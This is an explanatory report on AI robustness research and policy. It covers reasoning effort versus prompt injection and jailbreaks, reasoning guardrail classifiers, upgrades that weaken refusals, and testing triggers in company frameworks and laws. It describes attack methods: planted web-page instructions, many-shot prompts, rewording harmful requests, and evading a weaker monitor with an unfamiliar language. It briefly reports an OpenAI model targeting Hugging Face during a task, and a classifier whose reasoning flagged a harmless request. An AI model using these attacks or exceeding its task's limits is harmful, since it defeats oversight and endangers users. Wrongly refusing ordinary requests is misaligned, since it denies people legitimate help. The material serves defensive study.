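Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can adjust how many steps they write. More reasoning generally makes answers more accurate. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (January 2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether it also helps a model resist attacks. They used o1-preview and o1-mini, which OpenAI has since replaced. They changed only the amount of reasoning and did not train the models against the attacks.

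In one of the deliberately artificial tests, the model had to solve a math problem while ignoring everything inside a marked block of text. The attacker controlled the block and tried to make the model answer 42, add 1 to the right answer, or multiply it by 7. Longer many-shot prompts worked better, as Anthropic had found. But at any given length, their success rate fell toward zero as the model reasoned more. When the goal was to multiply by 7, a little more reasoning helped the attacker at first, probably because the model needed it to do the multiplication.

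In another test, closer to real use, the model received a web page that contained the answer to a question, along with planted instructions to output the word "COMPROMISED". With enough reasoning, the attack's success rate fell to zero in most settings.

Zaremba and colleagues also had 40 people try to make o1-preview break its rules on subjects such as self-harm and extremism. The testers did not know how much reasoning the model was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest reasoning setting and 22.6 at the highest. The averages for the three settings in between were all close to 16, so the benefit did not grow steadily.

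To resist an attack, a model has to tell instructions from data, have a rule that covers the case, know that rule, and apply it to a new situation. Zaremba and colleagues say their results concern only the last of these. Giving a model more time to reason can't make up for a missing or vague rule.

This probably explains why more reasoning made little difference when a harmful request was reworded to look harmless. For example, a request for ways to plagiarize academic work without getting caught became a question about how people had done it in the past. An automated attacker that could freely reword requests succeeded within a few attempts, however much the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues blame the grader, which counted some answers as violations even though the model's rules allowed them. That explanation is reasonable for the plagiarism question, since the answer was general and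 fairly harmless. But much information has both good and bad uses, and a model can't work out a user's purpose by thinking longer about a request that doesn't reveal it.

Attackers can also target the reasoning itself. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less, which made it easier to attack, though the prompt worked less well on o1-preview. Attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in typical cases at all but the lowest reasoning setting, apparently because the model had got stuck in unproductive loops.

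Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, confirmed that small open models also benefit from more reasoning. But more reasoning makes the models less robust if attackers can see the intermediate steps, presumably because each step is another chance to reveal something harmful. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most in models that are already fairly robust, so it is a poor substitute for safety training.

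*Is Reasoning Capability Enough for Safety in Long-Context Language Models?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) found that greater reasoning effort cut attack success by more than 50 percentage points in the open model GPT-oss-120b. It also found that models with stronger reasoning ability were not reliably safer.

Extra reasoning makes every request slower and more expensive. Zaremba and colleagues point out that a developer can adjust the amount of reasoning while the model is in use, and can reserve the highest settings for cases where a mistake would do the most harm.

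### Reasoning in safety classifiers

A guardrail classifier can also reason before it gives a verdict. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) tested this on detecting harmful text and detecting answers that a source document does not support. They ran each classifier with and without reasoning and measured its accuracy, as well as its recall when allowed to flag at most 1% of harmless texts or supported answers.

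| Classifier | Accuracy, without → with reasoning | Recall at 1% false alarms, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, trained to detect harmful text | 76.9% → 80.6% | 40.0% → 13.8% |
| Lynx-8B, detects unsupported answers | 71.9% → 83.0% | 46.5% → 35.4% |
| Lynx-70B, detects unsupported answers | 76.4% → 86.5% | 55.9% → 52.7% |

Reasoning made all three classifiers more accurate overall, but they performed worse under the stricter limit. The safety classifier declined the most, catching only about a third as many harmful texts as it did without reasoning.

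The stricter limit matters because nearly all messages to a popular service are harmless. Suppose a chatbot gets a million messages a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. At its default setting, the safety classifier with reasoning caught 76.9% of harmful texts but also flagged 15.3% of harmless ones. At those rates it would stop 769 harmful messages and block about 153,000 harmless ones, which would drive users away. If the company lets the classifier flag only 1% of harmless messages, it blocks about 10,000 of them. The classifier then stops 138 harmful messages with reasoning and 400 without. A company that chose by overall accuracy would pick the version with reasoning, which lets more harmful messages through at the 1% limit.

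A classifier scores each text from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be harmful, and the company blocks everything above a chosen threshold. To reduce false alarms, the company raises the threshold. This works if the classifier gives middling scores to the harmless texts it is unsure about. But with reasoning, the classifier was overconfident, and most of its scores were close to 0 or 1, including many of the wrong ones. A threshold high enough to let through the harmless texts scored near 1 also lets through most of the harmful ones.

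Chegini and colleagues tracked the classifier's score as it reasoned about a harmless request for a one-minute YouTube script on making money with AI tools. At first, it gave the request a 9% chance of being unsafe. It then wrote that the topic might attract people vulnerable to scams and get-rich-quick schemes, and by the end the figure was 99%. The score also rose on average across the false alarms in the study, so the reasoning itself seems to have led to the mistakes.

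Combining the scores from both modes kept most of the benefits of each, although a company would have to run the classifier both ways. Reasoning alone could still be better where false alarms do little harm, such as when flagged messages go to a second check instead of being blocked. The study used open models, so commercial classifiers may behave differently.

### When an upgrade favors the defender

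An invented package and an invented password are much the same kind of error, but they hurt different people. The spies in the 2025 campaign lost time when Claude gave them passwords that didn't work, so a more accurate model would have helped them. When a programmer installs an invented package, the programmer is the victim, so a more accurate model hinders the attacker. Developers can often predict whether a gain in accuracy will help or hinder misuse by asking who relies on the wrong answers.

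Longer reasoning gives the model more opportunity to notice different kinds of problems, such as an instruction planted in a web page or a request that breaks a rule. This helps when the rule is clear and the model uses the extra time well, but the YouTube example shows that longer reasoning can also make a model surer of a wrong answer.

An upgrade that blocks more attacks can also make the ones that still succeed more harmful. More reasoning generally improves a model's answers, including those it gives to an attacker who gets past its refusals. The jailbreak tax, which is the capability a model loses when it is jailbroken, may be too small to offset much of that improvement, as it was for Claude Opus 4.6. If longer reasoning halves the number of successful attacks but makes each one three times as harmful, total harm rises by half.

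## What the cases share and how often offsets occur

The six upgrades that helped misuse differ in how much risk a developer can remove without losing the benefit. The table gives one measured result for each upgrade, but the results are in different units, so they don't show which upgrade did the most damage.

| Upgrade | Route to misuse | Who attacks | Measured effect | Best known repair | Does one property give both the benefit and the risk? |
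|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval of harmless documents | Weaker refusals | Nobody; a user just asks a harmful question | Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2% | A guardrail classifier on the answers | Yes, the documents' relevance to the question |
| Retrieval of strangers' text | A channel for outsiders | An outsider | EchoLeak could take data from Copilot without a click; no success rate | Fixed rules on what the system can send out | Yes, the model's use of text that others wrote |
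| Code execution with network access | A channel for outsiders | An outsider | A researcher moved a past chat to another account; no success rate | A check that requests belong to the user's own account | Mostly no, since installing packages doesn't require uploads to strangers |
| Longer context window | Weaker refusals | A user with a long jailbreak | On Claude 2.0, 5 examples failed and 256 worked consistently | Warnings around the prompt, or a classifier that checks it in pieces | Yes, learning from examples |
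| Steering toward truth | Weaker refusals | Nobody; a user just asks a harmful question | Attack success on AdvBench rose from 0.8% to 74.8% at the strongest setting | None tested for steering; protecting refusals worked in fine-tuning | Unclear; shared attention heads are one possible cause |
| Fewer errors | More valuable help | A user who gets the model's help | Working Firefox exploits rose from 2 to 181 between two Claude models | Access only for trusted users | Yes, accuracy itself |

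The last column helps explain why some repairs are harder than others. A retrieved page weakens refusals only if it is relevant to the harmful request, but pages also have to be relevant to be useful for answering questions. The developer therefore has to leave retrieval as it is and catch the harm later, for example by filtering the answers. Network access was easier to repair because honest users rarely need to upload files to a stranger's account. The same property can also both provide a benefit and reduce the risk, as accuracy about software package names does.

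A system with several of these upgrades may need several repairs. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that many real attacks combine techniques, such as a poisoned document that makes a model misuse a tool with too many permissions. They also warn that individual defenses rarely combine well.

### Why nobody knows the rate

An and colleagues found that retrieval markedly increased unsafe answers in 8 of 11 models. Takehi and colleagues found that image tools weakened refusals in all 11 models tested. These results measure how many models a single upgrade affected, not how many of the upgrades developers release raise misuse risk.

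To calculate that rate, someone would need a list of all upgrades, including the uneventful ones, and a safety test of each. Nobody keeps such a list. Researchers also tend to test the upgrades they already suspect and publish failures more readily than results that show no change.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers release 200 upgrades and 20 of them raise misuse risk. Researchers test 40, including 15 of the risky ones. They publish all 15 of those results but only 5 of the other 25. In the published results, 15 of 20 upgrades, or 75%, raised the risk, while the true rate is 10%.

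*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research group FAR.AI, notes that AI companies have usually described their safeguards in their own terms and compared each model with its predecessor. These reports can reveal a decline within one company, but they are hard to combine across companies to estimate how often offsets occur.

Incident databases have a different problem because they mix research findings with actual harm. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards, for example, includes an entry on Anthropic's research on long prompts, *Anthropic Reveals 'Many-Shot Jailbreaking' Vulnerability in Large Language Models*. The monitor classes it as a hazard because nobody had reported any harm, but the entry still lists physical injury and death among its harm types. A count of entries by harm type would include a research paper in a total that appears to measure injuries and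 deaths.

Even if a reader left out the hazards, the number of entries would still depend on which companies look for flaws and publish them. One entry is there because Anthropic published a flaw it had found, which another company might have kept private.

### Following models from one version to the next

Some studies avoid part of this problem by testing successive versions of a model, whether or not anyone suspects a fault. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models from seven families, with three generations in each. The models wrote 380,800 programs for 119 tasks in five programming languages. Each task involved an operation with a security risk, but the prompt didn't mention security.

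The researchers ran two tests on each program. One checked whether it worked, and the other attacked it with an input designed to exploit a particular weakness. They then calculated the gap between the two results:

gap = share that works − share that works and is secure

The gap is therefore the share of programs that work but are insecure. These programs are especially risky because a programmer who tests only whether the code works will accept them.

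In every family, the newest models wrote more code that both worked and was secure than the oldest ones did. With one attempt per task, the gap also narrowed from the oldest flagship model to the newest by a statistically significant amount in six of the seven families. At OpenAI, it fell from about 31% for GPT-4o to 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though it was slightly lower for GPT-5, at about 10%.

Google was the exception. The share of programs that worked rose from 69% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 94% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the share that worked and was insecure hardly changed, from about 31% to 28%. A larger part of Gemini's code was secure, but users still received almost as many insecure programs that appeared to be fine.

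Some weaknesses also came back in newer models. One task involved searching a text for a pattern. Earlier models used a plain text search, but the newest flagships from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek treated the pattern as a regular expression, a compact code for describing many possible matches. That makes the search more flexible, but some regular expressions take so long to process that an attacker who supplies both the pattern and the text can tie up the computer. This looks like a small risk offset, and an average security score would hide it.

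Santos de Moura and colleagues measured the security of code that models write for honest users, not whether the models refuse harmful requests. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested refusals in three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests. An uncensored model rewrote each request to get past the refusals, using two kinds of attack. In one, it tried many versions and built on the most promising. In the other, it made a single attempt at persuasion. Franco counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models rated the answer harmful.

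| Model | Many rewrites | One persuasive rewrite | Both attacks together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.52% | 3.00% | 5.76% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 5.02% | 0.42% | 2.72% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8.75% | 7.63% | 8.19% |

The success rate fell by about half between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, then tripled in Fable 5.1. But Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months later and used a newer attacking model, because the old one was no longer the strongest available. A better attacker may write more persuasive requests, so part of the increase may be due to the attacker rather than Fable 5.1. Franco acknowledges that this makes the comparison between the two models imperfect.

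Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 were tested against the same attacker, so that comparison is more trustworthy. But much of the improvement under repeated rewriting came from Fable 5 not replying. It replied to 56.1% of these attempts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8. Among the attempts that got a reply, the success rates were nearly equal, at 9.7% and 10.1%. However, Fable 5 was much better at resisting a single persuasive request, and missing replies did not explain that improvement.

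*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports more favorable results. Its testers found no universal jailbreaks in Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or the most recent Claude and GPT models they tested, but they called a jailbreak universal only if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. Franco instead counted every harmful answer. The two results are compatible because a model can fail on 8% of requests without any one jailbreak working on most of them.

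Changing the test between versions can also create a false impression of progress. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that jailbreaks raised the rate of unsafe responses by 7.57 percentage points, from 11.08% to 18.65%, compared with a rise of 19.8 points in the previous edition. But the models, prompts, attacks and graders changed between editions, and the paper warns that the lower figure is not direct evidence of safer models.

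All of these studies compare whole models rather than the same model with and without one upgrade. Customers can use the results to judge whether a new model is safer than the old one, but developers can't determine from them which change was responsible.

### Whether more capable models are safer

Making models more capable may not be enough to remove most risk offsets in later versions. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) found that, for an earlier generation of models, scores on about half of AI safety benchmarks closely tracked general ability and training compute. More capable models did better on truthfulness and against fixed sets of attacks. But ability had little to do with how well models resisted attacks that adapt to them, and more capable models tended to do worse on measures of weaponization risk. The weaponization result fits the case of the accurate model that gives attackers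 better help.

More recent jailbreak studies also give mixed results. *JailMeter* (2026) reports that 11 jailbreaks generally worked less well on newer Llama and GPT models. However, larger models were better at carrying out complicated jailbreak prompts, which could make them more vulnerable once their refusals failed. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) found that jailbreaks worked much less often on larger models within the Llama and Qwen families. But Phi-3.5-mini and Mixtral, which belong to other families, did not fit this pattern, so model size did not reliably predict jailbreak success overall.

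Public competitions provide a harder test because people can adapt their attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 models and got them to break their rules more than 62,000 times. GPT-4.5 was far larger than GPT-4o and scored better on tests of ability, but it was not proportionately harder to attack.

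The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which helped sponsor the competition, used its results to compare ability with robustness. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives an R² of 0.097, so differences in ability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in robustness.

A follow-up competition found almost the same relationship. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analyzed about 272,000 attempts to make 13 models follow an outsider's instructions and hide that they had done so. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The correlation between ability and attack success was −0.31, and squaring it gives the share of the variation that the two have in common:

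(−0.31)² ≈ 0.096

More capable models were slightly harder to attack, but the result was not statistically significant. With only 13 models, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.55 in either direction to reach the usual significance threshold, so the competition was too small to rule out that greater capability moderately improves resistance to attack.

A company's training methods seemed to matter more than a model's capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar capability scores, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within the Claude family, attacks succeeded less often against the more capable models, at 1.3% for Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5.

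Dziemian and colleagues also tried 2,679 successful attacks on Gemini 3 Pro, a newer Google model. The attacks worked 16% of the time, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The real improvement is probably smaller, because participants had developed some of the attacks against Gemini 2.5 Pro and none against Gemini 3 Pro.

AISI attributes most of the progress to companies' effort on safeguards. It compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one and more than seven hours for the other. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) describes a similar difference within a single model, which took about five hours to jailbreak for help with biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. General ability can't explain this difference, since the model was the same in both cases, but companies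 had invested more in protecting against biological misuse.

Greater ability can make a system easier to attack. AISI gives the example of an attacker who writes in a language or code that the model understands but a weaker monitoring model does not. Teaching the model more languages could therefore let more attacks past the monitor unless the developer upgrades the monitor too.

Defenses are still improving overall. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says the success rates of prompt injection attacks have fallen over time. *Second key update*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, adds that safeguards remain fragile against sophisticated attacks and complex tasks, and heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* describes much the same situation in the following year's edition. These findings don't show that each upgrade was harmless, because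 companies were adding safeguards at the same time.

### Weighing fewer errors against more unsafe answers

An upgrade with a risk offset can still do more good than harm. Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful. Its developer adds retrieval, and the rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests rises by the amount An and colleagues measured for Llama-3-8B. Suppose also that the share of other answers with factual errors falls from 10% to 5% (invented figures).

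| | Without retrieval | With retrieval | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers to 1,000 harmful requests | 3 | 92 | 89 more |
| Errors in answers to 999,000 other requests | 99,900 | 49,950 | 49,950 fewer |

Dividing the errors avoided by the unsafe answers added gives the break-even point:

49,950 ÷ 89 ≈ 561

Retrieval does net harm only if the average unsafe answer is more than about 560 times as bad as the average factual error.

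The break-even point depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Break-even point |
|---|---|
| None | About 560 |
| 10,000 of the million requests are harmful | About 56 |
| Errors fall only from 10% to 9% | About 110 |
| A filter blocks nine out of ten unsafe answers | About 5,600 |

The same upgrade is therefore much more worrying for a service that attracts many misusers than for one that attracts few. The filter also makes a large difference, although a real one would block some harmless answers too, and the developer would have to weigh those against its benefits.

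The average harm of an unsafe answer is hard to estimate because a few answers may do nearly all of the harm. Suppose 88 of the 89 extra answers are as useless as Llama-3-8B's guide to escaping the police, and the last helps someone commit a fraud as bad as 100,000 factual errors. The average extra answer is then about 1,100 times as bad as a factual error, and retrieval does net harm even though the other 88 answers are harmless. A developer who read a small sample of the answers would probably miss the harmful one.

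The total also doesn't show who gets hurt. The chatbot's users benefit from fewer errors, but the victim of the fraud may never have used the chatbot.

### When people respond to the upgrade

The example holds the number of harmful requests fixed at 1,000, but that number might rise if misusers heard that the chatbot had become more willing to help.

Economists have studied a similar problem in road safety. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), Sam Peltzman argued that drivers respond to safer cars by taking more risks. He concluded that this and other offsets had almost completely canceled the benefit of US safety rules, so the rules had not reduced highway deaths. Some of his data suggested that the rules had reduced deaths among people inside cars but increased pedestrian deaths.

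Later evidence was less pessimistic. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Alma Cohen and Liran Einav, 2003) found that seat belt use in the US reduced total traffic deaths, though by less than the government had estimated. It found no significant evidence that wearing seat belts made people drive more carelessly.

The comparison with AI partly fails because Peltzman's offset requires drivers to change their behavior, whereas An and colleagues found that retrieval weakened Llama-3-8B's refusals even when the questions stayed the same. Evidence that drivers don't respond to seat belts is therefore no reason to doubt that finding. Misusers also have different motives from drivers, since a driver with a seat belt still wants to avoid a crash, while someone who wants to commit fraud has good reason to switch to a more helpful chatbot.

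Peltzman's idea applies better to honest users, who may check a model's work less carefully as it improves. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite earlier research in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure. A matched comparison of a model's answers would miss this kind of offset because it doesn't measure how people use them.

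## What developers and laws require when a model gains an ability

A developer is unlikely to find a risk offset unless something prompts it to test the changed system. The main triggers for testing are companies' own safety frameworks and a few new laws. Most apply to new or more capable models, and few to new features on existing models.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework for managing their models' most dangerous abilities. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they have served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU.

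### When company frameworks call for a new test

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closest to covering new features. It applies to any release that could plausibly reach one of OpenAI's danger thresholds, unless an earlier report on safeguards has already addressed the risk. Examples include every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, an agent that substantially advances what such systems can do, and an update with an unexpectedly large gain in ability. "Significant new features" on an existing model also count, but only if they make OpenAI's earlier reports on that model no longer reasonably applicable. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, decides unclear cases.

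Adding retrieval, code execution or memory can therefore count, but only if the feature also matters for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks or AI that improves itself, the areas for which OpenAI has set thresholds. Some of these thresholds take tools into account. For instance, one of OpenAI's biology tests covers whether a system can order ingredients for a weapon over the internet.

OpenAI measures these abilities using a version of the model that almost never refuses, together with the best supporting software available. This is a sensible way to find out how much an attacker could get from the model, and it can cover some future tools in advance. But it can't detect weaker refusals, because the tested version hardly refuses anything. If retrieval weakened a model's refusals, as it did for Llama-3-8B, the model's score could stay the same. Weaker refusals would matter for OpenAI's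 separate assessment of safeguards, which can include resistance to jailbreaks, but the framework requires those safeguards only for models that reach a threshold.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) ties its tests more closely to training. The company fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it outside Google. It repeats the full assessment for a later version only if that version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if the company believes the gain could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Google DeepMind typically checks for such gains after a further round of training.

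Connecting an unchanged model to a new tool involves no further training, and the framework doesn't list it as a reason for a new assessment. Google DeepMind could still do one, since it reviews risks both before and after release. It also tries to test each model with the kind of software people are likely to build around it. A test with a code interpreter might cover the later launch of a similar interpreter, though probably not a new connection to users' email.

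In April 2026, Google DeepMind added a lower set of thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. So far these cover biological, chemical and similar weapons, and the risk that a model undermines human control, but not ordinary data theft. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the lower thresholds but notes that the framework still relies on the company's own judgment, with limited outside accountability.

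Anthropic reports on risk mainly on a schedule. Under the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company publishes a Risk Report on all its public models every three to six months, and an extra analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analyzed. A new tool triggers neither, although a later Risk Report could cover the tool if it affected a catastrophic risk. However, one of Anthropic's thresholds depends partly on access. It concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily, that can reach sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage leading to a global catastrophe.

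A lot can change between reports. For example, the Claude upgrades that together made the October 2025 leak possible could all have fallen between two Risk Reports. But Anthropic (2026) explains that it extended its earlier testing interval from three months to six in October 2024 because rushed tests were of lower quality.

| Company | What triggers a new assessment | Does a new tool on an existing model count? | Harm covered |
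|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A new frontier model, a major advance in agents, an unexpected jump in ability, or a significant change in how people can use a model | Sometimes, if it makes earlier reports out of date | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Google DeepMind | A new frontier model, or a later version with a material gain in ability | Not by itself | Severe harm, and significant harm for some risks |
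| Anthropic | Every three to six months, or a significantly more capable model | Not by itself | The most severe harms, such as threats to human existence |

OpenAI now decides what to monitor partly by whether tools are involved. *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model targeted Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to complete a task. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) says that in response, OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as the one it calls Sol. It previously monitored only the runs it considered riskiest.

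The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. It protects against models that misbehave during research, but it doesn't require OpenAI to test a new public feature for misuse. OpenAI also said it would revise the Preparedness Framework to better reflect the environments models operate in.

### Deep research and ChatGPT agent

In February 2025, OpenAI launched deep research, which lets a model browse the web for many minutes and write a report with sources. According to its system card, a public report on a release's abilities and risks, OpenAI and outside testers looked at risks that came with browsing, including hidden instructions in web pages and the collection of people's personal information. Before launch, OpenAI strengthened its privacy protections and trained the model to resist malicious instructions it found online.

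OpenAI also tested deep research against the Preparedness Framework then in force and rated its overall risk medium. Some biology tests suggested that OpenAI's models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats.

OpenAI released deep research to customers on its most expensive individual plan on February 2 but didn't publish the system card until February 25. OpenAI had tested the feature before release, but for about three weeks customers could use it without being able to read the test results.

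The card soon became out of date again when OpenAI let deep research read users' email, which it could not do in February. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes an attack, apparently ShadowLeak, that outside researchers reported in 2025. In testing, it worked 50% of the time when a user asked for deep research on the day's emails. Testing the feature against malicious web pages in February could show how well the model resisted hidden instructions, but not what an attacker could steal from a mailbox that the model couldn't yet open.

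ChatGPT agent followed in July 2025. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), it combined deep research with a remote browser, a terminal for running code, and connections to outside services such as Google Drive. This combination met the three-part condition for data theft. OpenAI released these abilities as one product, so it could test them together before launch.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card*, the company's summary page, lists terminal access and a broader range of users as new risks that called for more safeguards. OpenAI limited the terminal's network access. It also turned off ChatGPT's memory for the agent at launch, so that attackers could not use it to steal sensitive data through hidden instructions. Removing one feature was easy, but it meant users had to repeat information that ChatGPT would otherwise have remembered.

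OpenAI treated the release as High capability in biology and chemistry, which activated the safeguards its framework requires at that level. The UK AI Security Institute found seven universal jailbreaks while testing the safeguards against biological misuse.

ChatGPT agent shows that a company can apply its framework to a product as well as to a model alone. But it was also a new model, in the same family as o3, so OpenAI would have had a reason to test it even without the new tools. It is therefore weaker evidence of what a company does when it connects a tool to a model it has already released.

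### Releases in 2026

OpenAI's "dots", launched on September 29, 2026, are agents that combine even more abilities and keep working when the user is away. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) says each dot has its own computer and works across the apps its user connects. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling meetings, arranging travel and debugging computer systems among their tasks.

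A dot connected to a user's mailbox would meet the same condition if it had any way to send data out. OpenAI's protections include a separate workspace for each dot, rules the user can set, and a separate check before a dot acts. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* also describes permissions and approvals. Approvals may not help much if users become careless, as Claude Code's users did. The separate check could do better because it doesn't rely on the user's attention, but judging how much better would require a measured failure rate.

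In August 2026, OpenAI added failure rates of this kind, for prompt injection, to the system card for GPT-5.6. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that few attacks succeeded when testers typed them into the chat, but more succeeded when they arrived through tools or outside content. A company that published only the chat results would make a model with tools look safer to customers than it is.

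OpenAI also publishes cards for updates to existing models. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the card for an October update, has separate sections on tests for jailbreaks, prompt injection and hallucinations. These tests go well beyond the areas in the Preparedness Framework, so OpenAI could drop them without breaking the framework's rules.

### The EU's code of practice

The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Companies can sign it to show they are meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most powerful models and focuses on weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

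A company that follows this chapter gives the EU's AI Office a Model Report, which explains why the company considers the model's risks acceptable. It has to update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation. The code's examples include a material change in what the model can do because of further training or "access to additional tools". If the company makes the change deliberately, it has to finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it also has to update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

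Under the code, a tool can therefore be a trigger even if nobody has retrained the model. Google DeepMind's framework uses almost the same test, which is whether a change undermines the company's reasons for accepting a risk. But the framework applies it to new versions of a model and doesn't give tools as an example.

The tool still has to affect one of the serious risks the code covers. A terminal that made a model much better at attacking computer networks could require a new assessment, but a connection to a mailbox might not, even if strangers could use it to steal a customer's messages.

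### Three state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, publish a safety framework, and review that framework at least once a year.

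The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but a large developer has to explain in its framework how it decides when a modification is large enough. Fine-tuning a model could clearly qualify. Connecting an unchanged model to a search engine is more doubtful, because this changes the product around the model but not the model. A developer could use that argument to avoid publishing a new report, and the text of the law doesn't settle whether the argument is correct.

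New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's law closely, so the question of whether a new feature is a substantial modification should be much the same in both states. When a critical safety incident occurs, the main difference is the deadline for large developers to report it, which is 72 hours in New York and normally 15 days in California. Neither reporting duty requires a developer to test a feature beforehand, because both begin only after an incident.

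Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), describes it as the first state law to do so. An auditor could notice that a company had left an important feature out of its assessments. But with only one audit a year, people could use a feature for months before the auditor looked at it.

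| Rule | When it applies | Does a feature added after release trigger anything? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Before release, after material changes, and usually every six months for the most capable models | Yes, if it materially undermines the case for accepting a serious risk |
| California's SB 53 | On release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Unclear if the model itself hasn't changed |
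| New York's RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | Probably the same as in California |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual audits from 2028 | Not the audit, which happens once a year |

Companies are addressing these laws in documents separate from their main safety frameworks. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to cover California's law and the EU code, and kept the Preparedness Framework for its wider approach. Anthropic deals with the legal definition of catastrophic risk outside its Responsible Scaling Policy. A commitment missing from a company's best-known framework may therefore appear in the document it wrote for these laws.

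### Harms too small for the rules

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident. The incident must also involve certain behavior, such as giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

The data leaks in Copilot and Claude are probably far below these limits. If a leak cost each affected company $5 million (an invented figure), a single incident would have to hit more than 200 companies to pass California's limit, even if all of the loss counted as property damage. It would have to hit 40,000 companies to cause $200 billion in damage, roughly where OpenAI's definition of severe harm begins.

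Even the 2025 espionage campaign might not qualify, because people oversaw Claude's most important steps. The damage would also have had to be very large.

The frameworks best cover cases where a model gives attackers more accurate help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that the Astra model had reached the highest cybersecurity threshold because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore had to meet stricter requirements before releasing it. The framework has no comparable threshold for an email assistant that reveals one company's secrets, however easily an attacker can fool it.

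Ordinary privacy law covers part of this gap. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organization must assess any use of personal data likely to pose a high risk to people before that use begins, and review the assessment when the risk changes. Connecting an assistant to employees' mailboxes could therefore trigger a review even if the model stayed the same. But the duty often falls on the company that uses the assistant, and that company can't examine the model as closely as its developer can. The regulation also doesn't protect business secrets that contain no personal data.

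For everything else, customers depend largely on developers' voluntary tests, on how developers handle outside reports, and on settings that customers can change themselves. Anthropic, for example, at first ruled a report of the leak from Claude's sandbox out of scope. eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces New Safeguards in ChatGPT to Prevent AI Prompt Injection* describes a Lockdown Mode that limits or disables features an attacker could use to steal data. The mode is optional, so it protects only customers who know about the danger and are willing to lose some features.

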